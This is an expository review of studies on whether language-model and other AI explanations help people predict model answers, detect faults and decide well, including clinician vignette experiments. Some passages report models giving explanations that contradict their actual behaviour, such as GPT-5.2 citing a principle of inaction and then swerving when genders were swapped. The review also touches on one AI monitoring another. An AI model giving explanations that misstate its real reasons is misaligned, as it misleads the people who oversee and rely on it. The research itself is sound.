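A language model's explanation often makes a general claim that readers will apply to other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) test whether such expectations match the model's actual answers, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. Language models write questions related to the explanation, and people say what answer the explanation implies for each one. The researchers drop questions for which the explanation implies no answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the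 model gives the answer people expected.

Precision doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. If a model's explanation is that all birds can fly, and it then answers that penguins can fly, the explanation passes the precision test because the two are consistent, even though the answer about penguins is wrong.

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said pork belly was not hard to find there. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01), although raters agreed moderately with one another (0.39). Chen and colleagues warn that training a model to win human approval may therefore not make its explanations more precise.

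The study didn't measure how well the models could be predicted without explanations, so it can't show that explanations improved prediction. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did about as well on the related questions, someone who knew the facts and ignored the explanations might have predicted the models' answers nearly as well as someone who used them.

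Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison and got an encouraging result. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to classify records from seven datasets, three of them medical, and to explain their answers. One task was to decide whether a patient with chest pain had heart disease. The researchers then picked a second real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers and predicted the model's answer for the second record, once without the explanation and once with it.

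Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. Because a high starting accuracy leaves little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example with the nurses, this is 0.08/0.40, or 20%. The 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The average across models was 43% for diabetes records and 6% for moral dilemmas.

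These gains could occur even if the explanations did not reflect the models' own reasons, because any sensible account of heart disease might help an observer predict a sensible model's answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanations with those from other developers' models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a normalised gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, but never by more than 4.3 points. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information that other models' explanations lack, but most of the gain comes from information that other models could also provide.

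The average also includes some bad failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

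Yes-or-no answers are convenient for these tests, but many medical uses of language models involve longer texts. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the tests to tasks such as summarising news. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article on the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording. Similarly, a test for software that drafts hospital letters would have to measure whether readers can predict what a letter will mention.

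### Human observers gained much less

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as observers, while Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both people and models. They gave 28 volunteers a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's next answer. The volunteers' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference, about 14 correct predictions in 700, could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

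The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, and had trouble when the alteration concerned something the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

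Language models gained far more from self-explanations. Averaged over explanations from three models, a weaker observer gained about 30 points and a stronger one 15. Part of the gain may have come from the observers being more willing to answer. On one type of question, the weaker observer scored only 40.5% without explanations, worse than guessing, which suggests that it often declined to predict. The model observer's predictions also matched those of the human volunteers only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for them.

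Mayne and colleagues' result is therefore encouraging for using one AI system to monitor another, but it is weak evidence that a doctor would learn to predict the system. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and explanations from newer models might help people more. Still, the rise in confidence is a concern, because a doctor who is much surer of what an assistant will do, but hardly any better at predicting it, may check its work less carefully.

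### Developers looking for faults they don't know about

Developers also use explanations to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. This is harder than predicting an output, because nobody tells them where to look.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income. Six used graphs from a readable model of the same kind as the 2015 pneumonia model, and five used SHAP, a feature attribution method. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the model's graph of predicted income rise sharply at exactly 38.

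Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified about 2.5 of the six problems, even with any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a success. Most of the successes came from two fairly direct questions, about whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work and how to improve it from 20 mistakes. The other four problems were hidden in the data, and participants caught them only 11 times out of a possible 44. Their average confidence that they understood the displays was 5.6 out of 7.

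Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Some saw displays with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they considered it about as ready for deployment as the others did. People read the readable model's graphs more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's. The two studies show that trained people can see evidence of a fault and explain it away. Neither study included a group without explanation tools, so the results don't show whether the tools made people worse at finding faults.

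Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues included such a comparison group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image networks to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a hospital tag pasted onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. For the experiment with people, they used networks that recognised dog breeds. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the conditions included a warning about possible irrelevant cues. The table shows the median rating for networks that relied on such a cue.

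| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of concepts chosen in advance | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of defective networks from 4 to 3. This helps somewhat, but 3 is neutral, and a developer who feels neutral about a defective network may still release it. The influential training images also lowered the rating of networks without defects from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious in general. Only participants who had the warning and saw the importance of chosen concepts rejected the defective networks.

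This pattern fits how the methods work. A heat map can highlight a hospital tag only if the developer tries an image that has one, and a concept method covers the tag only if somebody has listed tags as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps of X-rays often highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it, so even a developer who suspected the tag could get a false alarm.

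*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some of these explanations can reveal unknown cues. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a cue with those of models that don't. But a developer might not notice a measurable difference between the two sets of explanations, especially if they have only the defective model.

Newer work suggests relying less on what people notice in a display. In Liu and Yang's 2026 experiment, GPT-6 Astra used a calculation tool to analyse a network and identified the group of patients whose deaths were missing from the training data. The counterfactual test can also expose faults. GPT-5.2's explanation of the driving dilemma did not indicate that gender mattered, but swapping the men and women immediately showed that it did. A developer can similarly check whether a program relies on hospital tags by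 adding a tag to an X-ray and running the program again, but only if the developer thinks to test for tags.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The confidence of the data scientists and of Hong and Roth's volunteers resembles what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how a device worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. They had recognised the device and known its purpose, and had mistaken this for knowing how it worked.

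Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in people reading AI explanations. They gave SHAP explanations of individual outputs to people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. The participants had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

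This may help explain the gap, in the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, between how well people felt they understood a model and how well they did when tested. It also means that the timing of a questionnaire affects the ratings. A doctor who rates an explanation right after reading it is likely to rate it higher than one who has first had to predict what the program would do with three other patients, and the second doctor's rating is probably the better one to use.

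### Predicting well and deciding badly

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, results on a prediction task did not predict results on real decisions. Someone who is better at predicting a program's outputs can still make worse decisions. Suppose a program is wrong about 20 of 100 patients. A doctor who can predict every output and always follows the program gets 80 patients right. A second doctor who can predict only 70 of the outputs, but corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes and never overrules a correct output, gets 90 right.

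*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. All four versions gave the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

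In the first two experiments, participants predicted the model's price before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model made the best predictions. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which is easy to remember. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model made the worst predictions of any group. Although participants predicted the visible two-feature model better than the hidden eight-feature model, they followed its prices for ordinary apartments no more closely.

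The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Participants who could see the model's workings had the information needed to spot this mistake, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visibility made people worse at correcting the mistake. The numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the odd layout. People who could predict the model well also had their own inflated prediction in front of them when they made their estimate. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the prediction step.

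Two changes seemed to help. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings then did no worse than the others. In the fourth, some participants got a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and the results for the visible and hidden models no longer differed significantly. However, the participants were not property experts, and an estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms without a message.

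## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

In the apartment experiments, everyone received the model's price estimate, but only some people saw how the model had calculated it. Any difference between these groups therefore came from the explanation. Many other experiments compare people who get advice with an explanation to people who decide alone. If the first group does better, the improvement may come entirely from the advice rather than the explanation.

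### What the AI-only condition isolates

In the AI-only condition, people see the AI's output without an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows why this comparison matters. It lists eight earlier studies in which explained advice seemed to help, but in all eight the AI did better alone than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with explained advice. The AI was right 87.0% of the time, so someone who accepted its every answer without reading an explanation would have done better than both groups.

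In the standard design, each participant decides alone, sees the AI's answer and may revise, then sees the explanation and may revise again. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 27 master's students, who solved visual puzzles by choosing the panel missing from a grid of figures. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heat map from a different network. The researchers paid the students for each correct answer and told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

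| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the AI's answer produced the entire gain of 11.8 percentage points between the first and last stages. If they had measured only those two stages, they would have credited the gain to the answer and explanation together. The explanation increased only confidence. That increase was statistically significant, but some of it may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since no group got a third look without an explanation. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the explanation on accuracy.

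In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students harder puzzles and randomly assigned them to receive AI advice with or without an explanation. Students working alone got 24.6% right, while those who had the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference.

### Reliance and appropriate reliance

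Appropriate reliance depends on telling right advice from wrong, and how often people follow advice doesn't measure that ability. Suppose, for example, that people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces a correct decision.

| | AI's answer only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
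| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| All advice followed (of 100) | 82 | 90 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 + 10 = 82 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

With explanations, people follow the AI's advice in 90 of 100 cases instead of 82, and their accuracy stays at 82%. They reject only 5% of the correct advice instead of 10%, but they follow 70% of the wrong advice instead of 50%. Even with the same accuracy, patients would be worse off if the four new mistakes were missed cases of pneumonia and the four avoided mistakes were unnecessary X-rays.

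Accuracy can also rise when people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. For two-way decisions,

accuracy = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice followed) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

If explanations had instead made people follow both right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often, they would have followed 76 pieces of right advice and 11 of wrong advice. They would have rejected the other 9 pieces of wrong advice, for 76 + 9 = 85 correct decisions. The gain of three comes entirely from following an AI that is usually right. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same change would have lowered accuracy.

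Final decisions also don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because a person may have agreed with the AI from the start. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that account for this by using the person's first, unaided decision. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

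Suppose the people in the example would have decided 60 of the first 80 cases and 14 of the other 20 correctly on their own, and that they never change an answer the AI agrees with. When they see only the AI's answer, relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.60, and relative self-reliance is 10/14, or 0.71. When they also see explanations, the first rises to 16/20, or 0.80, and the second falls to 6/14, or 0.43, because they switch to the AI's answer more often whether it is right or wrong.

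### Whether explanations help people spot wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because people have little reason to reject advice from an AI that is much more accurate than they are. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the review that influenced the AI or gave a short argument for the LSAT answer. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and people earned a larger bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so always following the AI would not earn it.

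On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported the answer. No type of explanation, including those written by a person, did significantly better than the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This did not happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves. The participants' comments suggest that few used the explanations to check the AI. In the comments the researchers analysed, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlights to skim the text.

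These results predate language models that could write fluent explanations for any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such explanations. They asked 320 online participants to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. One group saw only the prediction of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The other groups also saw an explanation the model had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

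In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only its prediction, but more persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. The increase over the prediction alone was of borderline significance for mildly persuasive explanations, and reliance seemed to taper off for extreme ones, whose exaggerated language may have put readers off. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

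The researchers then looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. Much of the additional reliance occurred when the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a gain in accuracy. 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw a written explanation. In a separate comparison, some saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

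Mishra and colleagues report an increase in "appropriate reliance", but they use the term for the share of correct final decisions, which is accuracy. Explanations raised it by 2.1 points (from 61.8% to 63.9%) for people who saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points (from 63.1% to 66.9%) for people who also saw the two separate conclusions. Across both comparisons, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be chance. The effect on accuracy was therefore

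0.75 × (74.6 − 69.9) + 0.25 × (37.7 − 40.0) = 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9 points

The gain is real, but it does not show that participants got better at spotting wrong advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, higher than any group did. The estimate for rejecting wrong advice is also less precise than the one for following correct advice, because each participant saw only about four pieces of wrong advice. Given the reported margin of error, explanations could have done anything from lowering the rejection rate by about 8 percentage points to raising it by about 4.

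Showing people the two separate conclusions had a clearer and more worrying effect. When the conclusions from the photographs and the technical details agreed, seeing this raised the share of right advice people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Both conclusions also came from the same model, so they could share a mistake.

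### Making people think first

Perhaps people don't benefit from explanations because they don't read them closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. One made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, another showed it only if they clicked a button, and the third asked them to decide before seeing it. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic pauses serve the same purpose. Because clinicians are hard to recruit, the researchers used 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour.

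A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and chose the right one 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. The screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful reader could notice that the rice, for example, was missing. The table gives the results for finding the right ingredient, with the three new designs combined.

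| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Designs that make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The new designs clearly reduced overreliance, but on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their accuracy on those questions improved by 19 points, which should have added almost 5 points to overall accuracy. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have lost most of that gain on the questions where the AI was right.

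Every group with an AI also saw explanations, so we can't tell whether the 8% was due to the explanations or just to seeing a wrong answer. The experiment does show that the timing of advice matters, which affects how to interpret the three-stage experiments. Asking people to decide before they see the advice is one of the designs that reduced overreliance, so people may rely on advice more when a screen shows them everything at once.

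Participants who trusted the system more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the new designs raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Raees and Papangelis's later review supports the general approach. It found that designs that make people think were among the few interventions that improved appropriate reliance, while feature attributions and example-based explanations had no effect.

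### Giving people the evidence

People can also check an answer against its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 online participants an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. One group saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. For the windmill claim, the explanation of the verdict quoted a statement from one of the documents that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

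The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but people who received one read less. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. An explanation that quotes the evidence may save time, but fewer people will notice if the quotation is misleading.

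Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people assess an AI critically. That is plausible, but all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show what difference the evidence made. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so the experiment also did not measure whether they judged the claims correctly. The researchers had originally asked whether each claim was true or false, but changed the question because people in trial runs often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints this experiment, so the two publications count as one result.

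### A task on which explanations helped

The main exception is Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, in which 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 got right and four that it got wrong, so a student who accepted every answer would have scored 60%. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%.

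The next table compares this result with those for cars and fact-checking. In each pair of numbers, the first is without explanations and the second is with them. "Resisted" means the LSAT students chose the right answer instead, the car buyers rejected the advice, and the fact-checkers asked for more research.

| Experiment | Right advice followed | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
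| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Warren and colleagues, verdict explained | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, uncertainty explained | 72.8% → 71.4% | 64.5% → 67.9% |

Only the LSAT students improved substantially in both columns, as appropriate reliance requires. This may be because a reader can check the steps of an argument about a logic question against the question itself. The students still accepted or failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

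It is hard to say how far this result will generalise, because each group had only 20 students and the figures for wrong advice depend on four questions. The paper also prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice, so at least one is probably a misprint. The questions were in English, and the researchers did not test how well the students knew the language, so the explanations may partly have helped them understand the questions.

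The result also conflicts with that of Bansal and colleagues, who found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. Their explanations were at most two sentences long. When Cohen and colleagues gave these explanations to another group of students, the students got 55.5% right, compared with 72.5% for those given ChatGPT-5's explanations. This suggests that the content of an explanation matters, though they did not test which features made the difference. Pay probably doesn't explain why explanations helped with the LSAT questions but not the puzzles, since Cohen and colleagues paid the same amount per correct answer for both. The kind of task may not be the reason either, because the two tasks used different AI models.

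### Pay, feedback and what participants know

Pay may matter more in other comparisons. Marusich, Mishra and Warren and their colleagues all paid participants a fixed amount, so participants earned nothing extra by checking the advice carefully. Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely less on AI advice when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort of finding it. A doctor has stronger reasons than an online worker to catch a mistake, but may have less time. Still, incentives alone are not enough to make explanations useful. Bansal and colleagues paid for accuracy and found no benefit from explanations.

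The experiments also differed in whether participants received feedback. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. told participants after each decision whether they had been right, and one person judging book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers. Mishra et al. gave no feedback, so participants could not learn that agreement between the photographs and the technical details meant nothing. Doctors are often in between, because they may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until days later, if ever.

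The AIs were also wrong far more often than a hospital would probably accept. Researchers need enough mistakes to measure how people respond, so they choose questions on which the AI is wrong 16% to 50% of the time. If an AI is wrong once in 50 cases, its users see few mistakes and may stop looking for them. These experiments cannot show whether an explanation would help such users notice a rare mistake.

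The participants in these experiments were online workers, students and ordinary car buyers, and most knew little about the case beyond what was on the screen. Someone predicting a stranger's income from a table has no independent information to challenge the AI with. A doctor, by contrast, has usually examined the patient and may reject a false pneumonia alarm because the lungs sound clear, with or without an explanation from the program.

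## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Researchers mostly study how clinicians use AI advice in vignette studies, in which the clinicians judge written or imaged cases instead of treating patients.

### Heat maps of a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the larger experiments in the journal JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read vignettes describing nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, physical examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, the kind of information that can help reveal that a pneumonia alarm is false. For each patient, the clinicians assessed separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease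 was causing the respiratory failure.

The clinicians judged the first two patients without AI, and their 73% accuracy served as the baseline. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well and 231 to see only the predictions. Three of the six vignettes were systematically biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient safety website.

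The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heat map coloured features that reveal age on an X-ray, such as low bone density. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

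| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of the heat maps with the biased models at 2.3 points (2.2 from the rounded figures), which was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. The heat maps did little to correct this.

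These heat maps seem to have been faithful in the respect that mattered, since they showed that the model relied on bones and not on lungs, but they still weren't useful. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the faults obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. But clinicians can't see from a coloured collarbone alone that the model is responding to age. They have to know that colour marks the areas that influenced the prediction, realise that bones are no evidence of pneumonia, and then discount the prediction. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, and this experiment suggests that such a review is a weak safeguard.

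A hospital's model might be sound for some patients and biased for others. If clinicians there reacted as they did in the experiment, the model would need to be sound for about 80% of patients for its benefits to offset its harms without heat maps, because 0.80 × 2.9 is roughly 0.20 × 11.3. With heat maps, it would need to be sound for about 67%. That difference would be worthwhile if it were real, but the experiment can't rule out that heat maps make no difference when the model is biased.

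The clinicians in the Michigan experiment treat patients and do not specialise in reading images, so they may have understood the heat maps less well than specialists would. But specialists have not gained much from heat maps either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it amounts to one more scan read correctly for every five surgeons.

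### Marks that point to the finding

When a radiologist circles a shadow on an X-ray, the circle shows a colleague where the disease is, unlike a heat map. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested such marks on 222 physicians, some of them radiologists and the others in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight cases, each with a short patient history, an X-ray and a suggested diagnosis. The X-ray came with or without an annotation marking the finding, and a label attributed the advice to either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

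In the six cases that Gaube and colleagues could analyse, annotations improved the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66% (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.41% (p = 0.120). Only the first improvement was statistically significant, but that does not show that the groups differ. The two estimates are close, and the published analysis did not test the difference between them. On the hardest case, the annotation seemed to help the radiologists a good deal too.

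All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the annotations could have raised accuracy simply by making physicians more likely to follow it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also tested only correct advice, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance. Gaube and colleagues' annotations are weak evidence about explaining a model, because they marked the disease and not what had influenced an algorithm. The experiment does show that physicians with less practice at reading X-rays can benefit from being shown where to look.

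### Explanations in a dermatologist's vocabulary

A heat map leaves the reader to work out what is special about the coloured area. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that step. They had 14 dermatologists annotate 3,611 magnified images of skin lesions and trained a network to detect the features that dermatologists look for, such as white lines or grey patterns. The network diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two melanoma features. The system then listed the features and outlined them on the image. The explanation was faithful by design in that the listed features determined the diagnosis, but it did not explain how the network had detected them.

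Clinicians diagnosed skin lesions first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles they identified correctly, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The gain from the explanation was not statistically significant among the 116 participants. However, the explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. When the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was higher if the AI's reasons overlapped with those the clinician had given earlier. This is consistent with people trusting explanations they find plausible.

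A year later, the same research group obtained a better result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, while a camera tracked their eyes. In the first round, they saw only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same lesions in the same order, this time with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to slightly less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

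Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The new network was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image, and the screen showed only the explanation the network was most confident in. Dermatologists may also do better the second time they see a set of images. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, but accept that a difference in diligence between the rounds could have affected the results. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether dermatologists improved without them.

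The redesigned network predicted the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs so that it could also learn from images nobody had annotated. A feature shown on the screen therefore may not have contributed to the diagnosis. If the gain in accuracy is real, it came from an explanation that was less certain to reflect how the network reached its diagnosis than the 2024 explanation, which produced no significant gain.

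### Radiologists and a chain of thought

Language models can give reasons in ordinary medical prose that clinicians can read without training. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of presenting these reasons. In November and December 2025, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

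One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
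| List of five | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points |

The radiologists who saw a chain of thought also beat those who saw only a diagnosis, by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning helped the radiologists recognise and correct the model's mistakes.

This group also received better diagnoses, which is a simpler explanation and fits the results at least as well. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got 16 cases right instead of 15. One case is 5% of the test, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The remaining 2.2 points are well within the margin of error.

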